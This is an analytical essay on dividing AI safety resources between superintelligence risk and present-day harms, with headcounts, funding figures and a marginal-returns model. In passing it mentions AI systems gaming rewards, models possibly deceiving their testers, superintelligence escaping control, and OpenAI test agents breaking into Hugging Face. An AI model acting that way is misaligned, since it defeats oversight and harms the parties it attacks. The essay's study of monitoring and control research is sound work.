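# How much AI safety effort should go to superintelligence, and should a few specialists do it?

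## What is being divided, and between which problems?

Safety research is meant to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Its researchers and funders disagree about how much of it should concern systems already in use and how much should concern future systems that are far more capable. They also disagree about whether a small group of specialists should work only on the future systems, or a large share of AI researchers should each spend some time on them.

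### The two groups of problems

Present-day AI harms are harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, unsafe products and job loss. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a philosophical paper on what the field should cover, cites a taxonomy that adds hateful output, leaks of private data and the energy used in training.

Advanced AI risk is the risk of catastrophe, including human extinction or permanent loss of control, from AI systems much more capable than today's. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Open Philanthropy, a funder that investigated the subject early, distinguished the risk that people deliberately misuse such a system from the risk that its makers accidentally lose control of it.

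The argument for expecting accidents, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise it, starts from the claim that more capable systems will probably have more agency, which is roughly the ability to take long sequences of actions towards a goal without supervision. These systems' goals may then conflict with human interests, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and because training is an unreliable way to instil the goal the designers had in mind. Researchers have already seen training fail this way on a small scale, when systems that learn by trial and error collected their reward in ways nobody intended.

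Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives a reason to treat superintelligence as a separate problem, not just a larger version of the present one. It compares a self-driving car with an imagined corporate server. Engineers design most of the car's model of the world, so they can specify that it waits for a cyclist coming up on the right. The server has learned for itself how billions of customers influence one another. No human could understand that model, so no human could write detailed safeguards into it, and an order to maximise profits might have terrible side effects. Today's language models also learn things from data that no engineer specified, so the feature Hibbard used to distinguish future AI is already partly present.

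Examples make the difference clearer. One project on advanced AI risk is debate. People can correct a system only where they can judge its answers, which becomes hard once the system knows more than they do. In a debate, a second system, often a copy of the first, challenges the first one's answer, the first defends it, and a human judge decides who won. Researchers hope she can pick the winner even when she could not have answered the question herself. Another project studies the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Researchers test whether that text faithfully records how the model reached its answer, and whether someone reading it could catch a harmful plan.

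A project on present-day harms might measure whether a face-recognition system misidentifies people of one race more often than people of another. Another might study recourse, such as how a bank whose software refuses someone a loan could tell her what she would have to change to get a different decision. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the AI ethics and AI safety communities and found facial recognition and recourse almost only on the ethics side, and chain-of-thought monitoring only on the safety side.

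Interpretability, the study of how a model turns inputs into outputs, is hard to assign to one side because people on both sides want it. Those worried about loss of control want it because a model might deceive its testers, in which case good behaviour in tests proves little. It also matters to people worried about discrimination, since a program's decisions alone may not reveal that it discriminated in reaching them.

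The two communities are usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety", labels that *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts for convenience. But "AI safety" can also mean all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this broad sense, under which a study of biased lending counts as safety research. A tenth of "AI safety" is therefore a different amount under each definition, and a proposed share means little unless its author says what the total includes.

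Sorting problems by date does not settle how to divide them either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written for governments, covers "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its chapters cover scams and labour-market effects as well as biological weapons and loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) places downstream impact assessment next to loss-of-control risk assessment in one chapter.

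### Four resources

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the dispute as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mention talent, funding and attention. Computing power is another, because experiments on large models need a lot of it. These resources differ enough that the right answer for one may be wrong for another.

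Researchers' time is the simplest case. A researcher who spends a week on debate can't spend that week on lending software, unless the project serves both.

Money is less rigid, because donors have purposes of their own. A grant for work on extinction takes nothing from work on discrimination if the donor would never have paid for the latter. But in a national funding agency with a fixed budget, one side's gain is the other's loss. Money also turns into work slowly and at uneven prices. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a count of spending on risk from superintelligence, assumed that the winners of a large grant round in 2015 spent nothing that year and 37 per cent of the money in 2016, since funds take months to pass through university administrations. It also warned that a researcher who leaves a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost roughly ten times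 as much as before. She would not necessarily achieve ten times as much. One side's share of the money can therefore rise while its share of the people stays the same.

The main competing use for safety research's computing power is often outside safety research. Large AI companies own many of the chips that a big safety experiment would need, and could otherwise use them for capability research (research meant to make AI systems able to do more) or for paying customers. Some work on present-day harms, such as interviewing people whom a benefits agency's software has turned down, needs hardly any chips. Devoting nearly all of safety research's computing power to advanced AI risk might therefore do little damage to work on present-day harms, but moving the same share of researchers would severely weaken it.

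Public and political attention can grow for both sides at once. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. A person can think so because she fears losing her job, extinction, or both, and a politician can respond to her without choosing between those concerns. But attention is limited in narrower settings, because a legislature has only so many sitting days and an official report only so many chapters. When Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to emerging risks, they dropped bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They meant the report to complement other assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. Whether the dropped subjects lost attention overall depends on how much notice governments take of those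 other bodies.

### The average share and the next person

"Advanced AI risk should get a fifth of safety research" is a claim about an average, the share of all the people or money in the field. A graduate choosing a job or a donor with one more grant to make faces a different question, which is where the next person or dollar would do the most good. Economists call the good done by that next person or dollar the marginal return.

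The right overall split of researchers and the right choice for the next recruit can seem to conflict. Suppose that 100 people do safety research, that 10 of them study advanced AI risk, and that the right share is 30 per cent. If nobody already in the field changes subject, the next 28 newcomers should all study advanced AI risk, which would bring the total to 38 of 128, or about 30 per cent. Most of the field should still work on other problems. Someone who says that every new recruit should study advanced AI risk may therefore agree with someone who says that most safety researchers should study present harms.

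An early and influential case for more work on advanced AI was about where additional effort should go. In October 2014 MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, compared the safety of human-level AI with climate change. It argued that thousands of capable people were already working on climate and only a handful on AI, so "on the present margin" much more first-rate talent should go to AI and much less to climate. This leaves the ideal ratio open, and the argument weakens as the small field grows. Hibbard made a claim about the eventual total when he wrote that "ultimately there is no limit to the effort that ethical AI merits". Even if he is right, that doesn't help someone decide what to work on this year.

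### How the dispute arose

The two communities have different origins. Roytburg and Miller trace the safety side to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that the possible outcomes of superintelligence are so extreme that people must work on its goals in advance. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. The ethics side grew out of longer traditions of studying technology in society. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harms. Its two main conferences date from 2018.

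Before 2014 hardly anyone did technical work on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI estimated that about five people worldwide did, excluding non-technical work, safety work on existing or near-future systems, and occasional work by people who understood the problem differently. The first large grants came in 2015, after Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that in July the institute chose 37 research teams to receive about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of the $7 million. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, called it the first investment in managing the technology rather than making it more intelligent (Business Insider, *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help*). He exaggerated a little, because AI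 Impacts counted $1.75 million of spending in 2014 at MIRI and an institute in Oxford. But the grants did bring in university researchers from outside that small group, which raised the question of how widely the work should spread.

The dispute became public in 2023. In March, many AI scientists signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Between the two, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes this line to criticize it. The editors were making a version of the distraction argument, the claim that attention to advanced AI risk takes attention or resources away from present-day AI harms.

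This fight is much less visible in research papers than it was in newspapers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper in their collection for how far it engages with the other side, and checked all the unusual cases themselves. Only 32 papers set out to reject the other side's framing, most of them from ethics, while 95.4 per cent fell into a category called "disengagement". That figure is better evidence of separation than of hostility, because papers in this category often had no reason to engage with the other side. A paper on noisy data, for example, has no particular reason to discuss discrimination or extinction.

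In 2026 the argument moved into ordinary politics. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in August. By mid-September, after a leading researcher had resigned from Anthropic, the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development, as Benedict Collins describes in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, wants a ban on superintelligence. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* still makes the older complaint that people should ask who checks a system's outputs and who is accountable when it fails, rather than focus on superintelligence.

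### How much, and how widely

The size of the effort and its spread are separate questions, though people tend to answer them together. Size is the total effort on advanced AI risk, which researchers often count in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time, or the same amount of time from several people working part-time. Spread is the number of people who share that total. Ten full-time specialists make ten FTE, and so do a hundred researchers who each give a tenth of their time. MIRI reached its figure of five by adding most of the working time of four people to small fractions of several others'.

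The hundred part-timers would bring more kinds of expertise and carry the subject into more laboratories, while the ten specialists would know it better and lose less time switching between subjects. Price, who wants both kinds of risk covered, fears "inefficient specialisation" if the communities work apart. They mostly work apart now. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences and found that 6,442, about 6 per cent, were on safety or ethics. Among researchers who had written at least two of those papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one community.

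How much effort should go to superintelligence is a separate question from how widely that effort should be spread. Someone could consistently want the effort to stay small and still want every AI student to learn the basics, or want it ten times larger but confined to a few dedicated institutes. Evidence that very few people work on a problem is relevant to the first question, but it doesn't settle whether the next hundred should be specialists. If outsiders contribute little without years of preparation, that bears on how widely to spread the work, but not directly on how many specialists to fund.

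## How many people and how much money does each side have?

Estimates of the field's size usually start from Stephen McAleese's headcount. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents did technical research on AI safety and about 100 did non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). In September 2025 he put the figures at about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in all. He counts only people who work mainly on risks from advanced AI.

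### People

McAleese made the count by listing organisations, which he found through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool. He listed 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. He guessed how many people worked full-time on safety at each from its staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications. He put the number at 50 for Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest technical entry, 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind. The European Union's AI Office, also with 50, is the largest non-technical entry.

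The result is an estimate of how many people work at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, as a university researcher told McAleese, who agreed. It leaves out academics who study the same problems in ordinary computer science departments, and company engineers who split their time between making a model follow instructions safely and making it score better. It also leaves out several Chinese institutes. The counts for listed groups can be too low. McAleese gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 people, but someone who works there thought 18 was more accurate.

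Other errors make the total too high. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25 people, but a staff member guessed that only a quarter of its work concerned very advanced AI. The non-technical list also counts 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are best known for work on surveillance, labour and other present-day harms. So the 1,100 includes some people from the other side of the dispute.

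McAleese keeps raising his estimates for past years. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had done technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was more than 100. This is partly because in each new search he finds organisations that had existed for years, which raises the earlier totals as well as the current one. He also changed his model. He used to assume that an organisation grew steadily from one person to its present size, but he now assumes that it has been its present size since it was founded, so the model counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010.

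That second change makes the early figures nearly useless. The technical organisations on McAleese's list that existed by 2013 add up to 51 people, while MIRI counted about five at the time. MIRI used a much narrower definition, but that alone can't explain a tenfold gap. Someone who was in the field in 2015 told McAleese that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high and that 30 was the most they could believe. The current figures are more likely to be too low. One reader pointed out that if newly found organisations keep turning up at the same rate, the true number of technical people is 50 to 100 per cent higher than the present count.

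The growth between 2022 and 2025 is therefore also uncertain. An increase from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is about 40 per cent a year, and the non-technical side appears to have grown fivefold. But 294 of the 489 non-technical people on the 2025 list are at organisations founded by 2022. Some of those organisations grew in between, but some of their staff were presumably already there in 2022 and went uncounted. The curve McAleese fitted to his technical data gives growth of 21 per cent a year, which is probably too low because his method puts too many people in the early years.

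80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says that several thousand people work on major risks from AI. This conflicts with McAleese's estimate less than it seems to. If the real total is 50 to 100 per cent higher than his, it is between 1,650 and 2,200 full-time equivalents. Counting people also gives a higher number than counting full-time equivalents if many of them work part-time. The evidence doesn't allow an estimate much more precise than between one and four thousand, depending on who counts.

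The same method would hardly work for present-day AI harms. The people who study biased lending or fake videos work in law faculties, sociology departments, consumer agencies, newspapers and the compliance departments of banks, and few of those places would describe themselves as AI ethics organisations. A list of organisations that do would miss most of these people, so a short list would not show that present-day harms are the neglected side.

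### Papers

Counting publications avoids this problem, since a program can sort papers by subject without data on where their authors work. Safety and ethics together made up 6.3 per cent of the conference papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, put safety at about 2 per cent of AI articles published from 2017 to 2022. Its figure is lower partly because its total covered AI research worldwide, including a great many articles that apply AI to medicine or engineering. The two counts also defined safety differently. Research on superintelligence must be only part of either share, and neither count measured it separately.

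Counting papers is also a poor way to estimate how many people work in a field. It misses someone at a policy institute who writes briefings for ministers but never submits to a conference, and it can count the same people repeatedly when a university group puts six names on each of ten papers. Labels that researchers choose for themselves can overstate growth. McAleese found 45 people on Google Scholar who listed "AI governance" as an interest in 2022, and over 300 in 2025. Some of the new ones had probably been doing the work already, before they had a name for it.

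### What the main funder commits

Money for work on advanced AI risk is easier to trace than people are, because one donor dominates. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training new people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

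A commitment is a promise of money that may take years to arrive. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, covers three years. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new research organisation called Resolution. When a funder signs many such grants in one year, the total committed is more than the organisations will receive from those grants that year.

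The share of Coefficient's own giving that goes to AI is also hard to pin down. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, put total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, which makes AI's share about a third. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, half of it for AI. But KSL reports that in July Coefficient also raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health, to $1 billion. With more than $150 million for biosecurity, these sums exceed $2 billion even before counting farm animals, another of Coefficient's large causes. Most likely, some of the sums are promises spread over several years and others are a single year's giving, so "half" may not be AI's share of giving in 2026 alone.

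Not all of the AI money pays for research on superintelligence. Epoch AI's grant will help it expand its work on the economics of AI, which is useful to people worried about jobs as well as those worried about extinction. Field-building money produces researchers, who may then choose their own topics.

Critics give larger totals. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology industry culture, maps the organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI and their donors. Fortune (2025) reported in November that she had counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her October 2026 map shows about $2.9 billion.

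Weiss-Blatt's $2.9 billion total includes both money already given and money that donors are expected to give, so it can't be compared with an annual budget or treated as what the field has spent. Projections can make up much of such a total. Coefficient's commitments for 2024, 2025 and 2026 add up to a little over $1.5 billion, and two thirds of that is the estimate for 2026, made before the year was over. Adding a few more years of projections would raise the total further, even with every item reported accurately. Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors supply most of this money, which matters for how independent the field can be.

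### What governments spend

Government institutes are easier to see in McAleese's headcount than in any funding total. He counts 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute across his two lists, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American centre, together about an eighth of everyone he found. The European office also enforces the EU's AI law, much of which concerns systems already in use, so its staff do not all belong on one side. Berger told Smith that the government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

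The British institute also gives grants through its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 OpenAI gave it $7.5 million, bringing the fund to more than £27 million, or about $34 million at the exchange rate used in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Individual projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The fund is among the largest of its kind, but it is only about a fifth the size of Coefficient's one grant to Resolution.

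### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has more money on paper than any funder discussed so far. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, nearly all of it a stake in OpenAI. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year.

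In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" but set no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within the year. By early December it had approved grants worth $1 billion over eight months and had paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The foundation's size is therefore $167 billion if measured by what it owns, $25 billion by what it has promised, $1 billion by what it has approved, or a few hundred million by what it has paid.

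Most of the money the OpenAI Foundation has given so far is not for advanced AI risk. Of the $41 million it gave in 2025, $40.5 million went to 208 community nonprofits for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI’s Foundation To Donate $40.5 Million In Grants to US Nonprofits*). A second round in October 2026 gave $50 million to 163 more, including arts organisations and local newspapers (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities*, 2026). In 2024 the foundation gave only $7.6 million, but about a quarter of that was for safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on controlling superintelligent systems.

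The plans for 2026 and after do not define AI safety's share. Health, including Alzheimer's disease, is a major focus. The resilience programme covers model safety, but also products for young users and preparation for epidemics, whether natural or created with AI's help. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish AI as a tool that charities can use from AI as a problem that they can work on. A grant to look for an Alzheimer's drug with AI is the first kind, so it belongs in neither side's total. Until the grants are sorted this way, a headline figure of a billion dollars from an AI foundation is of very little use for estimating either side's funding.

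### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. KSL values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, and World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* values it at about $150 billion after the listing. The difference of about $38 billion probably comes from a rise in the share price rather than any additional giving.

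According to the company's listing documents, the pledges are voluntary and revocable. The founders have named no recipients and set no dates. They may give directly to charities, or put the shares into private foundations or donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity until the donor decides where it goes. World Journal, drawing on a report in Fortune, traces the pledge to a January 2026 essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In it he warned about the dangers of AI, but he said that people whom AI had made rich had a duty to deal with its economic consequences.

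Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its own shares into a Public Benefit Fund if shareholders approve, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. That stake would be worth about $75 billion at the flotation price, and the board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rose by half. The company would own the fund outright, and the only specific use it has mentioned is softening AI's effects on the labour market. This report counts those effects as a present-day harm, so the fund might become the largest single source of money on that side if it does what its announcement suggests.

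Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are about to become millionaires, and the company will match employees' gifts of shares. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027. The charities that KSL found preparing for these donors send cash to poor households or study wild animal welfare. One founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children. Coefficient, which Smith calls a favourite of Anthropic's executives, may well receive a good deal of the new money, but its budget shows that it could spend that money on malaria.

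We therefore have little idea how much of this money will go to advanced AI risk. One per cent of the founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Ten per cent would be more than the field has ever received in total. The founders could also give the field nothing without breaking any promise they have made. Whether researchers could use such large sums well is a separate question.

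Projections for the whole industry have the same gap. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the new fortunes would produce $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger told Smith that spending a tenth of that each year would come to about $40 billion, four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the estimate came from a model and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. It also covers money for all causes, not just AI safety.

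### Money for present-day harms

The best-known pledge on this side is $500 million over five years from Humanity AI, a coalition that ten American foundations launched in October 2025. One of its aims is to give underrepresented people more influence over how AI develops, and EPIC's *Fast Company* (2025) says the coalition plans to fund EPIC, an organisation that defends privacy. In November 2023, another group of ten foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Some foundations belonged to both groups, so adding the two pledges may count some money twice.

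Spread evenly, the Humanity AI money is $100 million a year. Coefficient committed three and a half times that to AI safety in 2025 and was on course to commit ten times that in 2026. Advanced AI risk now appears to be the better-funded side among private donors, which it certainly wasn't when MIRI counted only a handful of people in the field.

Philanthropy funds a much smaller share of the work on present-day harms than of the work on advanced AI risk. Banks pay staff to check that their lending software obeys discrimination law. Social media companies employ trust-and-safety teams to deal with fraud, abuse and illegal content, and in 2021 Meta said that it had about 40,000 people working on safety and security. Regulators, police forces and courts spend public money on the same problems. Most of these people would be doing similar work without AI, since fraud and discrimination predate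 it, so it is unclear what fraction of their time to count. Present-day harms receive far more resources than advanced AI risk if all of that time is counted, but fewer if none of it is.

Company spending is missing from the other side too. Coefficient's figures leave out what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spend on salaries and chips for their safety teams. In September 2026, OpenAI also committed $1 billion to help essential services in the United States defend themselves against cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) says that the help will include AI tools, training and technical support, so some of the $1 billion may be OpenAI's own products, at a value OpenAI sets. The money could count toward either side, because criminals already use AI to attack hospitals and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging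 Face in July. Counting it on one side would raise that side's total for the year by more than most of the grants mentioned above.

### A share of what?

Here are McAleese's 1,100 people as a share of three totals. The first total uses a number chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, and the second and third use rough assumptions.

| Total | Size | Share that the 1,100 make up |
|---|---|---|
| All safety research, if as many people study present-day harms as study advanced AI risk | 2,200 | 50 per cent |
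| All AI research, if those 2,200 are 6.3 per cent of AI researchers, as their papers are of conference papers | about 35,000 | about 3 per cent |
| Everyone who works to limit harm from AI, if trust-and-safety and compliance staff add 40,000 | 42,200 | about 2.6 per cent |

The 1,100 people working on superintelligence do half of all safety research but make up only 3 per cent of AI researchers. Someone who thinks superintelligence gets too much attention can cite the first share, and an opponent can cite the second. The third share, measured against everyone protecting the public from harm, is almost equal to the second, but only by coincidence. The second is low because most AI researchers are trying to make AI more capable or more useful, and the third because a great many people already work on ordinary harms. Recruiting from capability research could raise the second share without taking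 anyone away from present-day harms, whereas raising the third by moving people across would take moderators away from fraud.

The second share is also sensitive to the 6.3 per cent figure, though the table doesn't show this. If we used the Emerging Technology Observatory's 2 per cent instead, the world would have 110,000 AI researchers, and the 1,100 would be 1 per cent of them.

Comparisons with other fields have the same problem. Britain's statistics office counted 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023, including people who build and install equipment. People sometimes compare this figure with the 1,100 to show how small AI safety is, but a comparable count for AI safety would include every engineer who maintains a content filter or patches a server against AI-assisted attacks.

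The largest total is what companies spend on AI itself. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI would spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026. The same report projects that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and total spending of roughly $80 billion that year. Coefficient's expected $1 billion for AI safety is a little over 1 per cent of what this one company would spend.

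The amount of money on each side depends on what counts as safety. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that 29 new research companies have raised $23 billion over two years. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, was founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and has raised $8 billion. The company says its single goal is a safe superintelligence, and that it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. If its $8 billion counts as safety money, it is more than five times everything Coefficient committed to AI safety from 2024 to 2026. It could instead count as capability spending, which is far larger than safety spending. Investors presumably expect a product, which is a reason to count most of the money as capability spending, but the company has not published a split.

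## Does neglectedness show that advanced AI risk should get more?

People who want more effort on advanced AI risk often cite low headcounts like the ones above and argue that, with so few people working on the problem, one more makes a large difference. This is an argument from neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance. It was persuasive when MIRI could find only about five people in the field. The field now has a thousand or more, and one funder expects to commit over $1 billion in a year. Whether the argument still works depends on how fast the value of extra help falls as a field grows.

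### Three factors

Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours both compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours uses a version by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, in which each factor is a ratio. Importance is the good done by solving one per cent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people would solve with one per cent more resources. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person (or dollar) increases the resources. The three multiply:

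good per extra person = (good ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The percentages cancel, leaving the marginal return. Suppose that solving 1 per cent of a problem does 1,000 units of good, and that increasing resources by 1 per cent solves 0.1 per cent of it. If 200 people already work on the problem, one more increases resources by 0.5 per cent and does 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 units of good. With 1,000 people already working on it, one more increases resources by 0.1 per cent and does 10 units.

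Neglectedness in this formula measures only how few resources go to a problem, because importance is a separate factor. Neglectedness alone therefore can't show that a problem should get more. For example, hardly anyone works on preventing injuries from falling coconuts, and that is probably about the right amount of effort.

### The best split

If tractability stays the same as the field grows, importance and tractability combine into one fixed number, the problem's weight, w. The next dollar is then worth w/R, where R is the number of dollars already spent, so its value halves when R doubles. Adding up w/R over all the dollars spent gives total progress of w·ln(R), where ln is the natural logarithm. Returns are therefore logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of progress.

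Cotton-Barratt argued that we can expect roughly this pattern in research because people seldom know in advance how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need 100 to 200 years of work, 200 to 400, or 400 to 800. Then each doubling of effort has the same chance of solving it.

Now take two problems that share a fixed budget. The total good is w₁·ln(R₁) + w₂·ln(R₂). Moving a dollar from problem 2 to problem 1 gains w₁/R₁ and loses w₂/R₂, so it is worth moving money until the two are equal. Rearranged, w₁/R₁ = w₂/R₂ becomes

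R₁/R₂ = w₁/w₂

so the best split of the money is in proportion to the weights. With a budget of 100 and weights of 3 to 1, problem 1 should get 75 and problem 2 should get 25. The table compares this with some other splits.

| Split (problem 1 / problem 2) | Value of next dollar on problem 1 | Value of next dollar on problem 2 | Where the next dollar does more | Share of the budget wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
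| 20 / 80 | 0.15 | 0.0125 | Problem 1, by 12 times | 50 per cent |
| 50 / 50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Problem 1, by 3 times | 12 per cent |
| 75 / 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Equal | None |
| 90 / 10 | 0.033 | 0.1 | Problem 2, by 3 times | 9 per cent |

The last column shows how much of the budget a funder could lose and still do as much good by splitting the rest 75 to 25.

Problem 1 has three times the weight in every row, but extra money should go to it only until it has 75. After that, neglectedness favours problem 2. The best split gives the weightier problem more money, which makes it less neglected, so someone who thinks advanced AI is ten times as weighty as engineered pandemics should expect the best split to give it ten times the resources. The 12 in the top row applies only to the next dollar, and the advantage shrinks with each dollar after that.

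A small error in the split wastes much less than a large one. Overshooting to 90/10 loses 9 per cent of the budget, whereas staying at 20/80 loses half. If a problem is far below its best share, people can therefore be confident that it should get more without agreeing on what that share is. If it is already near that share, there is little to gain from arguing about the exact figure.

### How far to trust the rule

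The rule holds only if returns are logarithmic. If they fall off more slowly, so that progress grows with the square root of the money, the best split for weights of 3 to 1 is 90/10, which the table counts as too much for problem 1. If they fall off faster, so that the value of the next dollar drops with the square of what is already spent, the best split is about 63/37. Nobody has measured the shape of this curve for research on superintelligence, and it is hard to see how anyone could before superintelligence exists. Under all three assumptions, a 20/80 split gives problem 1 too little, but whether a 75/25 split gives it too little, too much or the right amount depends on the assumption.

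Returns also can't stay logarithmic down to zero funding, where the formula makes the next dollar infinitely valuable. Real projects have fixed costs. If the smallest useful team for problem 2 costs 30, the 25 that it gets under the rule would buy nothing, and a funder should give it either at least 30 or nothing. Returns can also rise for a while, because a field needs a critical mass of people who can check each other's work and teach newcomers. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, started with five fellows after a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. It now takes about 100 at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work in the field. The money that started it probably did more good per dollar than money given to the same cause a few years earlier, when there was nobody to teach the fellows. Advanced AI risk may well have been below its critical mass when MIRI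 counted five people, but the field has since passed that point.

A more serious problem is that people may neglect an area because they can't make progress on it. If a thousand capable researchers looked at a problem and chose not to work on it, the small number of people working on it is evidence of low tractability. Someone who assumes the problem has average tractability and then multiplies by a large number for neglectedness will greatly overestimate the value of working on it. The same is true of single grants. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, some proposals that look overlooked are ones that other funders rejected for good reasons, and part of a grantmaker's job is to find out which.

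Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* instead attributes the neglect to companies' comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in preventing the worst outcomes. A company that does careful safety work pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to everyone else. If this is why the work is missing, the gap is an opportunity rather than a sign that the work isn't worth doing. I expect this explains much of the shortage of money but less of the early shortage of academics, who mostly stayed away even though they didn't answer to shareholders.

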